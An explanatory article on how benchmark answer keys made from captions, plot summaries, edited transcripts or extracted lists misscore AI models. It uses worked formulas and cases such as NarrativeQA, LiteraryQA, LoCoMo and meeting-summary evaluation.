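# Scoring AI models against reference answers made from summaries, captions, rubrics and extracted data

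## What goes wrong when the answer key is made from something thinner than the input?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each item pairs an input, such as a photograph, recording, novel or patient's record, with a reference answer, the answer that counts as correct. Together, the reference answers form the answer key. Writing a key directly from the inputs takes a lot of skilled work, so many benchmark builders start from something shorter, such as a caption of the photograph, an edited transcript of the recording or a plot summary of the novel. The model still works from the full input, so a correct answer can lose marks, or a wrong one gain them, where the full input and the shorter version differ.

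*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on detailed image captioning, discusses a picture with the caption "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp". The caption is accurate but leaves out the cat's markings, the lamp's ceramic base, the grain of the wood and a spiral-bound notebook, all in plain view. Suppose someone uses this caption alone to write the test question "What is next to the cat?", with "a lamp" as the reference answer. If the notebook is right beside the cat, a model that receives the photograph and answers "a notebook" is correct, but the scoring program marks it wrong.

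The photograph is the raw input, meaning whatever the evaluated model receives. The caption is the intermediate representation, the thinner version the builder used to make the reference answer, "a lamp". The score, here zero, comes from comparing the model's answer with that reference. Because the caption leaves out the notebook, no amount of care in writing the question or scoring the answer can recover it unless someone goes back to the photograph. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, call any reference caption a "lossy compression" of the image and compare the problem to endlessly calculating more decimal places of pi.

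### Where the loss enters

The person or program that writes the question may have only the thin version. Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015), in *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, built a dataset called COCO-QA this way. Their program wrote questions from the captions in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, without using the photographs themselves. It would turn "A man is riding a horse" into "What is the man riding?", with "horse" as the answer. One item asks for the colour of "the teeshirt" and has "blue" as its reference answer, but the program could not check whether the picture shows a second T-shirt. The cat question has the same flaw, since "What is next to the cat?" seems to have a single answer only to someone who knows only the caption. A thin source also limits what a benchmark can test. The review *Visual Question Answering* (2016) says one of COCO-QA's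 major shortcomings is that it has only four kinds of question, all limited to the sort of thing COCO captions describe.

Even if the task itself is sound, the builder can also lose information when extracting the label. In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026) use language models to extract a structured list of topics, points and decisions from each meeting transcript, which then serves as the reference for marking summaries. They were concerned that a single model would systematically miss certain items, causing "silent reference loss". So two different models draft the list independently, and a later stage reviews the items on which the drafts disagree. This can catch an item that only one model misses, but not one that both miss, because the drafts don't disagree about it.

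Finally, the grader may see only the summary or caption, without the original input. *Describe Anything* (2025), which presents a model for describing chosen regions of images and videos, gives an example from another group's benchmark. The model described a man who clasps his hands, raises them and gestures as he talks. The judge, a language model that scores another model's output, did not have the video, only a one-line reference caption of a man in a black jacket standing on the left "as if reporting news". It gave the description 1 on a scale of 1 to 5 for hallucination (content with no basis in the input) because the caption mentions no gestures or expressions. According to the paper, both are in the video. The description also puts the man in a denim shirt instead of a black jacket, and the caption alone is not enough to determine which is right.

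The cat item suffers at all three points, since the question, the label and the marking all rest on the same sentence.

### Omission, distortion and convention mismatch

An omission is something true of the raw input that the intermediate representation leaves out. Omissions are often deliberate. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) told caption writers to describe all the important parts of a scene and leave out unimportant details. Writers also differ over what to mention. They are likely to mention an elephant in a picture, but Chen and colleagues found that people use a word like "bright" inconsistently. Collecting five captions per picture, as they did, reduces omissions but doesn't eliminate them.

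An omission from the reference can lower or inflate a model's score, depending on how the grader treats statements the reference lacks. A strict grader counts them as errors, which leads to false penalties, where a correct output is scored as wrong because of the reference or the scoring rule. *OACap* (2026), a video captioning paper from October, still lists this among the limitations of its own evaluation. The obvious remedy is to grade more leniently. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) instructs its judge to distinguish "absent from reference" from "contradicted by reference", and not to count correct extra details as hallucinations.

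A judge that sees only the caption can be told not to penalise objects the caption doesn't mention. This protects a model that correctly reports a notebook the caption left out, but it also protects a model that makes up a teapot, because the judge can't tell which object is really in the input. The teapot then earns false credit, meaning that a wrong output passes as correct because of the reference or the scoring rule. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) reports this problem in its own benchmark, which penalises wrong information about details the reference covers but can't reliably penalise wholly unrelated content, since some of what looks invented may be in the recording and missing only from the reference. The solution is to let the grader check the raw input, as the grading rules in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) do when they make the treatment of a vague claim depend on what the image clearly supports.

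A distortion is a statement in the intermediate representation or the reference that is false of the raw input. In *ECCV Caption*, Chun and colleagues (2022) found a COCO photograph of kites with the caption "A group of birds flying above the beach". Someone writing a question from that caption might ask what is flying above the beach and enter "birds" in the key. A model that correctly answers "kites" would then get a false penalty, while one that mistakes the kites for birds would get false credit. A model that ignores the picture could also get false credit by guessing "birds", since that is a likely answer for something flying above a beach.

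People who build answer keys from captions tend to guard more against captions that misdescribe the image than against captions that leave things out. *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (2022), which generates questions from captions automatically, states an important assumption that what a caption conveys is nearly always present in the image. The method needs this assumption for its answers to be true. It doesn't need the caption to cover everything in the image, which a one-line caption plainly can't do.

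In a convention mismatch, the model and the reference are both right about the input but follow different acceptable ways of answering. *Reverb* (2024), which describes a speech recogniser from the transcription company Rev, shows one utterance transcribed in several styles. The verbatim version begins "and and if you if you try and understand which ones there are", and the tidied version has "and if you try and understand which ones there are". Word error rate, the usual measure for speech recognition, is the number of words a system substituted, dropped or added, divided by the number of words in the reference. Scored against the ten tidied words, the verbatim version has three added words and so an error rate of 30%, even though no words were misheard.

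A mismatch in transcription conventions mostly causes false penalties. It gives false credit only if the task required one convention and the key follows the other, as when a model tidies speech it was supposed to transcribe word for word and the reference is tidied too. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) measured word error rates of 10% to 20% even between human transcripts of the same speech. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) addresses the problem by reporting separate error rates against verbatim and clean references.

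### How a comparison becomes a score

The simplest and most common scoring rule is exact match. The output has to be the same as the reference, so the notebook would get no credit. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of the scoring.

For longer answers, graders count statements. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference supports. Recall is the share of the reference's statements that the model's answer contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. If the cat caption is the reference, it contains three facts: a cat, a table and a lamp. One model reports all three and adds the notebook and the ceramic lamp base. Everything it wrote is true, but its precision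 is 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.75. Another model writes only "a cat on a table". Its precision is 1 and its recall is two thirds, which gives it a higher F1, 0.80, even though it reported less of the photograph.

Zhong and colleagues score meeting summaries with a similar pair of measures. They define accuracy as the share of a summary's claims that the reference list supports, and coverage as the share of the list that the summary includes. They add a third measure, completeness, for detail. If the reference records that a committee approved an extension through June 2026, a summary that mentions the approval without the date still covers the item but gets a lower completeness score.

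One reason to use a judge is that counting statements by hand is slow. Bean and colleagues found judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common arrangements: the judge gives a single response an absolute score, picks the better of two responses, or rates a response against a supplied reference answer. It calls the last arrangement particularly useful for factual tasks on which the judge may lack reliable knowledge. A judge is also least likely to notice a wrong reference on those tasks.

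Open-ended questions often have no single reference answer, so the judge works from a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry different weights. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, each criterion is a complete sentence worth up to 10 points. One criterion, for example, is that the response should recommend discussing the case with an oncologist. The judge gives full credit or none wherever possible, and the total is the sum of the points. A rubric can leave things out, as a caption can, so an answer may meet every criterion and still contain a mistake that no criterion addresses.

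Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of it. The cat item is supposed to measure how well a model understands a picture, but it partly measures how closely the model's choice of what to mention matches one caption writer's.

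### Why builders use intermediates anyway

The most obvious reason to make questions and answers from existing material is scale. When Ren and colleagues began, the only public dataset of questions about photographs had, by their count, about 7,000 questions on 1,500 images, perhaps too few to train large models. They converted existing captions into 117,684 questions with answers. Such reuse is common. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed took at least some items from earlier ones.

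Going back to the raw input can also be too expensive for a project. Chun and colleagues wanted to find every caption in COCO that fits a given picture, beyond the handful written for it. They judged full human annotation prohibitively expensive, so models proposed candidate matches and paid workers checked them. Reviewers' time was also scarce for Zhong and colleagues, who had people review the reference lists for 22 of their 114 meetings. The reviewers corrected a machine-made draft against the transcript, which is much quicker than writing a list from scratch.

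For some tasks, a thinner source produces better questions than the full input would. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) was designed to test whether a model can follow an entire book or film script. The stories in its training set average about 62,500 tokens (words or similar units), and the plot summaries average 659. Writing questions from the full stories was impractical and would have tempted annotators to ask about single passages. Working from the summaries, annotators asked about characters and events across the whole plot. They were told to imagine testing students who had read the story but not the summary.

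One of their examples, from the script of *Ghostbusters II*, asks "How is Oscar related to Dana?" The summary states that Oscar is Dana's son. In the script excerpt printed beside it, a reader has to infer this from a scene where a man makes faces at a baby and compliments "Ms. Barrett" on her good-looking kid. Here the summary produced a question that requires understanding and an answer that the script supports. But the annotators never saw the stories, and the people who wrote a second reference answer for each question also used the summary to decide whether the question was answerable. Neither group could have noticed if a book contradicted its summary or supported another answer equally well.

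### When nothing is lost

A key made from an intermediate can be complete if the input was generated from that intermediate. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) generated random scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders and stored each as a scene graph, a full list of the objects with their size, colour, material, shape and position. Software then drew the picture from the graph, so every object in the picture was already on the list. Each question is also a small program that produces the answer when run on the graph.

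A specification can also contain things that the picture hides, so Johnson and colleagues made sure that every object is at least partly visible. They left margins between objects to make "left" and "behind" less ambiguous, and they discarded questions that have no unique answer, such as the colour of the cube to the right of a sphere when several cubes are there. They defined one object as behind another if it lies further along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground. A model that uses "behind" in a looser, everyday sense could still lose a mark.

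CLEVR allows this much control only because its world contains so little. Johnson and colleagues caution that a hand-written program with built-in knowledge of that world might do well on the benchmark but fail in real settings, and they advise using CLEVR alongside other datasets.

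## How large can the scoring error be?

Outside artificial worlds like CLEVR's, answer keys are often partly wrong or incomplete, and simple algebra gives the effect on a model's score. The algebra depends on the task, because the reference for a question with one correct answer is either right or wrong, while the reference for an open-ended question can be entirely correct but incomplete.

### Questions with one correct answer

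Let A be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of questions it answers correctly, judged from the raw input. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong reference, and m the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong reference. Assume for now that the wrong references fall on questions regardless of which ones the model gets right. The model then gives a correct answer that matches a correct reference on a share A(1 − e) of the questions. It gives a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference on a share (1 − A)em. The observed score S is the sum:

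S = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)em

Suppose a strong model has A = 0.95, the key has e = 0.25, and m = 0. On a test of 400 questions, 100 references are wrong. The model answers 380 questions correctly, but 95 of those have a wrong reference, so it gets 285 marks and a score of 0.71. It appears to have made 115 errors when it made only 20. These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations scored against values extracted from patient notes.

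A model that answers everything correctly has A = 1 and scores 1 − e, here 0.75. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong references, so a score of 0.80 on this test would be a bad sign.

Rearranging the formula gives S = em + A(1 − e − em), so the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − e − em. In the example, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7.5. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), a paper on generating benchmarks automatically, derives a similar formula but assumes that both models are equally likely to match a wrong label, which makes the multiplier 1 − e. This slightly understates how much the gap shrinks when m is above zero, because a weaker model gives more wrong answers and so has more chances to match a wrong label.

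The shrinkage makes it harder to tell good models apart. Under the significance test in the same paper, separating a model that is 95% accurate from one that is 93% accurate by 1.96 standard errors takes about 1,080 questions if every reference is correct. With a quarter of the references wrong and m = 0, the expected scores fall to 71.25% and 69.75%, and the same comparison takes about 7,100 questions.

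The value of m depends on the questions. On a yes/no question it is 1, since there is only one wrong answer. On a question with four options, a model choosing at random among the wrong ones would match a wrong reference a third of the time, but real models don't choose at random. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

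These rates of agreement between models are a fair estimate of m if a model wrote the key, and a rougher estimate if people did. The exact value of m hardly matters for a strong model, since raising it from 0 to 0.87 adds only about one point to the measured score of 0.71. For a model with a true accuracy of 0.50, the same change would raise the measured score by almost eleven points, from 0.375 to 0.484.

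So far the reference errors have been independent of the model's errors, which nothing guarantees. There is still a limit without that assumption. If a reference is right, the mark is right, so marks can go wrong only on the share e of questions with wrong references. The observed score therefore can't differ from the true accuracy by more than e in either direction:

|S − A| ≤ e

For the model with A = 0.95, the lowest possible score is 0.70, when every wrong reference falls on a question it answers correctly. The highest is 0.80, when its wrong answers all match wrong references. Someone who knows only that the score is 0.71 and e = 0.25 can place the true accuracy only between 0.46 and 0.96, though statistical estimators can narrow that range if experts check a sample of the items.

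### Open-ended answers

Suppose a model writes a description or summary containing n statements. A share p of them is true, and the reference contains a share k of the true ones (the reference coverage). A strict grader credits only what the reference contains, so it credits about pkn statements, and the observed precision is about pk. The observed precision can be slightly higher, because a false statement also earns credit if the reference contains the same mistake or the grader matches too loosely.

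*OmniCapBench* (2026), a benchmark for detailed captions of video with sound, includes a precision score of this kind. Under its instructions, the judge counts a fact as "not covered" whether the reference omits it or contradicts it, and does not assess hallucination separately. A low score therefore means that the reference lacks much of what the model wrote, and it doesn't measure the rate of false statements.

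Now compare a detailed model with a terse one over a whole test set. The detailed model is the more accurate of the two.

| | Detailed model | Terse model |
|---|---|---|
| Statements written | 1,000 | 200 |
| True statements | 950 | 180 |
| True statements that the reference contains | 570 | 171 |
| True share, p | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reference coverage, k | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Observed precision, pk | 0.57 | 0.86 |

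The terse model scores 29 points higher than the detailed model. On the five-point scale that OmniCapBench uses, it would get a 4 and the detailed model a 3. Only 50 of the detailed model's 430 uncredited statements are false. The reference contains no errors and the grader makes no mistakes, so the reference's omissions alone reverse the ranking. The detailed model loses its lead once its coverage drops below 0.90, well above the 0.60 in this example.

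Coverage (k) tends to fall as a model writes more. If a reference lists 12 facts and a model makes 20 distinct true statements of the same size, at most 12 can match, so k is at most 0.60. A model that makes 10 true statements can reach 1. These differences in k matter because they can change how models rank. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (2022) analyses the scoring of systems that fill gaps in databases of facts, and assumes that every true fact has the same chance of being absent from the test set. If that held for captions, strict precision would shrink by the same factor for every model and their ranking would not change.

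A model also scores better if it has learned what a reference is likely to contain. *Describe Anything* attributes its model's low hallucination score partly to a lack of training on the benchmark's captions, which meant the model hadn't learned which types of detail they favour. The paper adds that such a metric discourages detailed captions.

A grader can treat the missing facts in other ways. *DisasterVLG* (2026), on describing images of disaster scenes, sets out two alternatives to strict precision:

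- The lenient version ignores statements that the reference lacks, and divides the matched statements by the matched plus the contradicted ones.
- The image-checked version also credits extra statements that a judge can confirm in the image, and divides by all the statements.

Suppose the reference contradicts half of each model's false statements and is silent on the rest. Lenient precision is then 0.96 for the detailed model and 0.94 for the terse one. The models are again in the right order, but both figures are too high and the gap between them is too small. Image-checked precision gives the true values, 0.95 and 0.90, if the image judge makes no mistakes.

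Adding recall only partly fixes the problem. If the 570 matched facts make up the whole reference, the detailed model has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.73, while the terse model covers 30% of those facts and has a much lower F1. But a terse model that covers enough of the reference can still get the higher F1, as with the cat caption. None of the variants in DisasterVLG raises recall for a visible detail that the reference lacks.

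Biologists have long faced a version of this problem, because a database may omit a protein's function if no experiment has detected it. In *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) work out what happens when an evaluation treats such unlabelled cases as negative. They score a classifier by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a fifth of the unlabelled cases are actually positive, a classifier with a true score of 0.875 appears to score 0.80. They prove that, as long as the recorded positives are correct, any classifier that does better than chance looks worse than it is. To recover the true score, an evaluator needs to know how many of the unlabelled cases are positive.

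### What helps a reader predict the reference?

Annotators wrote NarrativeQA's reference answers from plot summaries alone. Given the question, an ideal reader of the summary would therefore predict those answers at least as well as an ideal reader of the whole novel.

This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) proves a form of it in which adding noise to an observation can't improve the best decision someone can make from it. Anyone with the clean observation could add the noise themselves and then decide as they would with the noisy one, so every strategy available with the noisy observation is also available with the clean one.

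The unknown quantity here is the reference answer, which the annotators wrote from the summary, so the summary is the clean observation. The novel is the noisy one, even though it is far richer, because its extra detail had no influence on what they wrote. A reader of the summary could in principle pick a novel at random from all those that might have had this summary, weighted by how likely each is, and answer as the best novel reader would. Because the annotators never saw the real novel, the randomly chosen one is, on average, just as good a guide to their answers.

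If the aim is to predict the true answer, the summary is the noisy observation, and the best reader of the novel does at least as well as the best reader of the summary. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, apply the inequality in this direction to judges that look for errors in generated text. Without the source text, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. With it, they reached 0.78 to 0.80. Kumar and colleagues note that a judge's general knowledge is a second, unreliable source of information. The full input is therefore better for predicting the true answer, although the intermediate is at least as good for predicting the marks.

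The two ideal readers tie if the raw input completely determines the intermediate, because a reader of the raw input could then work out what the intermediate contains. The advantage of having the intermediate comes from choices that its writer could have made differently. Suppose a cat sits exactly between a lamp and a notebook, and half of all caption writers would mention only the lamp and half only the notebook. A program uses one of these captions to write the question "What is next to the cat?" and its reference answer. Someone who has the caption will match the reference every time, while someone who has only the photograph will match it at most 50% of the time, although both answers are true.

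The argument requires that the reference be connected to the raw input only through the intermediate. This assumption fails if an annotator has already read the novel, or if reviewers correct a reference against the original, as did those who checked the meeting lists for Zhong and colleagues. The argument also fails if a grader looks at the raw input, because the mark then depends on more than the answer and the reference.

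It also leaves out the limits of real readers. Nobody can sample a random novel that fits a given summary, and van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information by what a limited reader can extract, so computation can "create usable information", as when someone decrypts an intercepted message. Under this definition the inequality can fail, because a model might predict a reference better from a novel that states a family relationship than from a summary that only implies it.

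### Random and systematic errors

Under the independence assumption, reference errors are random with respect to the models, so they narrow the gaps between scores but keep the expected order, as long as fewer than half of the references are wrong. On a finite test, two models with similar expected scores can still swap places by chance, and a narrower gap makes that more likely.

Systematic errors in the references match some models' answers more than others', so they can change the ranking however large the test is. Suppose 5 references in 100 are wrong. One model gets 90 questions right, including those five, and scores 85. Another gets 82 right but gives the same wrong answers as the references on those five, so it scores 87. The first model is really 8 points ahead but scores 2 points behind. That is a shift of 10 points, the most a 5% error rate can cause (2e, where e is the error rate).

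*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulated independent and correlated reference errors in yes/no classification. Independent errors usually make a classifier look worse. Correlated errors can bias the result either way, but strongly correlated ones make the classifier look better. By the formula above, a classifier that is right 80% of the time scores 74% against a reference with 10% independent errors. If all the reference errors fall on cases that the classifier also gets wrong, it scores 90%. In Foody's most extreme case, a classifier no better than a coin toss would agree with a reference with 30% correlated errors on 80% of cases.

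Errors in the reference bias a comparison between two systems less if they affect both systems similarly. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons between pairs of medical tests, using an imperfect reference test. The estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference test's errors and the other test's errors were not. Odds ratios were more biased, even when the errors were uncorrelated.

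This sort of imbalance appears when a language model supplies the key. Kim and colleagues scored other models against a strong model's answers and found that this inflated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Models choosing the same wrong options can't explain this alone. If their errors were independent and m = 0.6, only models with a true accuracy below 37.5% would gain, so the models must also tend to fail on the same questions.

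In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), researchers studied ordinary label errors by gradually removing correctly labelled images from two standard image test sets, so that the mislabelled ones made up a growing share. More flexible and recent models tended to lead throughout on the original labels, but some rankings changed on the corrected labels as that share grew. This supports the general idea that reference errors can change model rankings. However, these labels weren't made from captions or summaries, so the study provides little evidence of how often lossy references have this effect.

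A rule for combining annotations can have a similar effect. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) examined a six-language benchmark for finding personal information in text. Two annotators had labelled nearly every item. When they disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the pipeline kept the first annotator's version 98.7% of the time. The researchers scored each annotator's work as if it were a system's output, once against the released key and once against a fresh expert annotation. Switching to the expert key lowered the first annotator's F1 by 4.95 points and the second's by 2.00, so the gap between them changed by 2.95 points. In Hindi, the second annotator moved ahead, but by less than the margin of error. These are human annotations, and the released key partly copies one of them, so the effect on models could be smaller.

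Lossy references are likely to cause systematic errors, because people leave things out by habit. The COCO caption writers, for instance, had instructions to skip unimportant details. A model with similar habits loses fewer points because of those omissions than one that describes the background.

### Why annotator agreement is not a ceiling

A model can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other, if the annotators make separate mistakes. Researchers often overlook this and treat the agreement between annotators as the highest score a model can reach. Suppose two annotators each answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. A model that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time. The ceiling against either annotator is therefore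 1 − e, where e is the annotator's error rate.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested whether a model can score higher than annotators agree with each other. They simulated annotators who shared an underlying tendency but labelled each case with some randomness. A simple model trained on their labels reached an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who reached only 0.58 against each other. The model scored higher because it had learned the shared tendency and always gave the likelier label. This advantage could disappear when the model lacked some of the information the annotators used. Model scores also tended to be higher in simulations where annotators agreed more, so agreement was still a useful predictor. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier count of 20 real systems that had beaten annotator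 agreement.

Agreement does limit the annotators' own accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that their average accuracy is at most the square root of their mean pairwise agreement, where the mean includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 1. The proof assumes that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. For the two annotators above, the mean is 0.84 and the bound is 0.92. With many annotators who agree at the same rate, the bound approaches 0.82. A model can be more accurate than either bound, because they apply only to the annotators.

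High agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee a high ceiling either. If two annotators both work from the caption that mistakes kites for birds, they will probably both answer "birds". They then agree perfectly and the upper bound on their accuracy is 1, but a model that correctly answers "kites" scores zero.

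## What happens when the key comes from a summary or an edited transcript?

### Novels scored against plot summaries

NarrativeQA's annotators wrote their questions and answers using only plot summaries from Wikipedia. Kočiský and colleagues matched each story to a summary by title and had people check the match. Annotators wrote ten questions and answers each, or about 30 per story, and software stopped them from copying the summary. The people who supplied the second reference answers judged 2.3% of the questions unanswerable.

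The answers still resemble the summaries more than the stories. About 44% of them appear word for word in the summary, compared with 30% in the full text. This affects scores because the usual measures for NarrativeQA count shared words. ROUGE-L, for example, measures the longest series of words that two texts have in the same order, with gaps allowed. A correct answer in the novelist's words can therefore score lower than one worded more like the Wikipedia summary.

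A benchmark can avoid the mismatch by giving the model the summary too, as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) does. But reading a short summary is much easier than reading a novel.

The alternative is to check the key against the full stories. *L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) is a set of long-document tests built partly from existing datasets, in which the researchers found many unanswerable questions. They gave each document to an early version of Claude that could read about 100,000 tokens, and asked it to answer the questions and explain its answers. If an answer differed greatly from the reference, or Claude replied that the document didn't contain one, they rewrote or removed the item. This can reveal a summary that contradicts its book, unless Claude makes the same mistake as the summary. However, L-Eval includes only 182 questions from NarrativeQA, on 20 stories.

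Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025), in *LiteraryQA*, repaired a much larger part of the test set. They reduced it from 10,557 questions to 3,785, mostly because they wanted only narrative books. They removed 5,207 questions on films, 573 on plays and 234 on non-narrative texts. They removed another 320, 6% of all the questions about books, because the summary didn't belong to the book. The original check missed this mismatch in 8 of the 177 books. Careful reading doesn't help a model answer these questions, because they are about a different text.

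Claude 3.5 Haiku then checked the remaining 4,223 questions and their answers, and rewrote whatever it judged unacceptable. It changed 1,608 items, or 38%. Some had real errors. One question was why a new ship came from Liverpool, when the summary mentions a new crew. Another was how a character chose to leave Oxford, and one of its two reference answers was "All of the undergraduate students." But Haiku also expanded "Aunt and uncle" into a full sentence with names, and Bonomo and colleagues found that it had reworded many items that were already acceptable. The share of wrong answers in the original key must therefore be well below 38%. When Haiku changed both the question and an answer, only 65% of the results were sound, so the researchers dropped all 308 such items.

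Haiku made these repairs from the summary, without the book. The guidelines require that each question be answerable from the summary alone and that each answer include only what the summary contains. This makes the key more faithful to the summary, but if the summary misreports the book, the error stays in the key. LiteraryQA's figures don't include such errors, or cases where the book supports a second answer that the summary leaves out.

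Bonomo and colleagues compared two models on the same 138 books before and after the repairs:

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, before | 0.217 | 0.229 |
| ROUGE-L, after | 0.253 | 0.230 |
| Exact match, before | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Exact match, after | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| METEOR, before | 0.286 | 0.275 |
| METEOR, after | 0.299 | 0.283 |

Gemini led on ROUGE-L before the repairs and Haiku led afterwards. Since Haiku wrote the new references, it may have gained mainly because it phrases its answers the same way. The METEOR scores fit this explanation, since both models gained about one point on that measure, which also accepts synonyms and other forms of a word. The paper concludes that models score higher on every measure after the repairs, but Gemini's exact-match score fell.

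The researchers also tested whether the repairs bring automatic scores closer to human judgement. Two of them rated answers from seven models, and they compared the resulting ranking with each measure's ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. After the repairs, METEOR's tau rose from 0.15 to 0.44, but ROUGE-L's stayed close to zero and GPT-4.1's as a judge fell from 0.35 to 0.33. With only seven models the margins of error are wide, so these results are weak evidence that the repairs helped. The raters had the reference answers and, in a second round, the summaries, so they couldn't have noticed a summary that misreports its book either.

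Researchers still use both versions. In *Storyline Trees*, Ou and Lapata (2026) tested their method on LiteraryQA, while *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) used stories from the original dataset and scored the answers with ROUGE-L.

### Conversations and the records behind them

A key can also contain facts that the model never receives. This happened in LoCoMo, a benchmark that Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* to test how well AI systems remember long conversations. Two language-model agents write each conversation. Each agent has a persona and a timeline of linked life events, and can share images. People then edit the conversation so that it is consistent over time and matches the timelines. According to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory*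 (2026), the conversations average about 600 turns over as many as 32 sessions.

Researchers usually test on ten of these conversations and leave out a category of adversarial questions. *ContextFact* (2026) counts the 1,540 questions that remain: 841 about single facts, 321 about dates and the order of events, 282 that combine several pieces of evidence, and 96 that also need background knowledge.

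LoCoMo's conversations, like CLEVR's pictures, come from a specification, but nothing guarantees that the model receives every detail the key relies on. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) checked the key and found a question with "Ferrari 488 GTB" in its reference answer. The speaker mentions only "this beauty", and the caption of the shared image describes a red sports car. The car's name appears only in a search phrase used to find a stock photo. Memory systems don't receive that phrase, so they can't work out the reference answer from the conversation.

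The audit found that the key was wrong on 99 of the 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. Some of these errors have causes other than hidden records. In one, a speaker mentions "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the key gives the date of the Sunday. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong person. Annotators can make such mistakes even with the whole conversation in front of them, so the share caused by a mismatch between the key's source and the model's input is below 6.4%.

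A system that answers every question correctly scores 93.6% if the judge follows the key. But the judge may be a bigger problem than the key. Maharana and colleagues scored answers by F1, and later evaluations switched to a language model, GPT-4o mini. The auditors wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every question and scored these answers with the judge and prompts used in published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of answers that named the right topic but missed every specific detail. It caught about 89% of answers with specific mistakes, such as a wrong name or date.

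Leaving aside errors in the key, a memory system that answers 60% of the questions correctly would score 85% if all its wrong answers were vague, because the judge accepts about 63% of vague wrong answers, which adds 25 points. If its wrong answers were all specific mistakes, the judge would accept about 11% of them, and the score would be 64%. A system that gives vague wrong answers can therefore score 21 points higher than an equally accurate one that makes specific mistakes, a gap more than three times the error rate of the key.

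The auditors have an interest in the result. Penfield says in another post that it is working on its own memory project, which would compete with the systems that report LoCoMo scores. Penfield's *Proposal* also proposes a replacement benchmark. But penfieldlabs published all 99 errors and its scripts, so anyone can check the errors against the conversations and confirm, for example, that the Ferrari isn't in the text.

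Papers from October and November 2026 still use the same 1,540 questions. penfieldlabs also reports that LoCoMo-Plus, a later extension with a new type of question, includes all the original questions, along with their errors.

### Meeting summaries

Zhong and colleagues mark meeting summaries against machine-drafted lists of points and decisions. They acknowledge that a correct model can lose marks if the list has gaps, and that a wrong model can gain marks if the list has errors. Their results suggest that gaps had a large effect for one type of meeting.

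Three models summarised 34 city council meetings, 22 internal company meetings and 58 White House press briefings. The judges accepted 69% to 72% of the claims in the council and company summaries, but only 42% to 47% of those in the press briefing summaries. The briefing summaries covered 81% to 96% of the items in the reference lists, about the same as for the other meetings. But they contained far more claims than the lists could match, with 1.41 claims per listed item, compared with 1.02 for the council meetings and 1.05 for the company meetings.

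For example, GPT-4.1 mini's summary of a January 2024 briefing made 48 claims, and the reference had 31 items. On average, the two judges marked about 31 claims as unsupported by the reference and 3.5 as fabricated, but they found no contradictions. The summary's accuracy score was 28%. The judges couldn't check the transcript, so the "fabricated" label doesn't prove that the model invented a claim.

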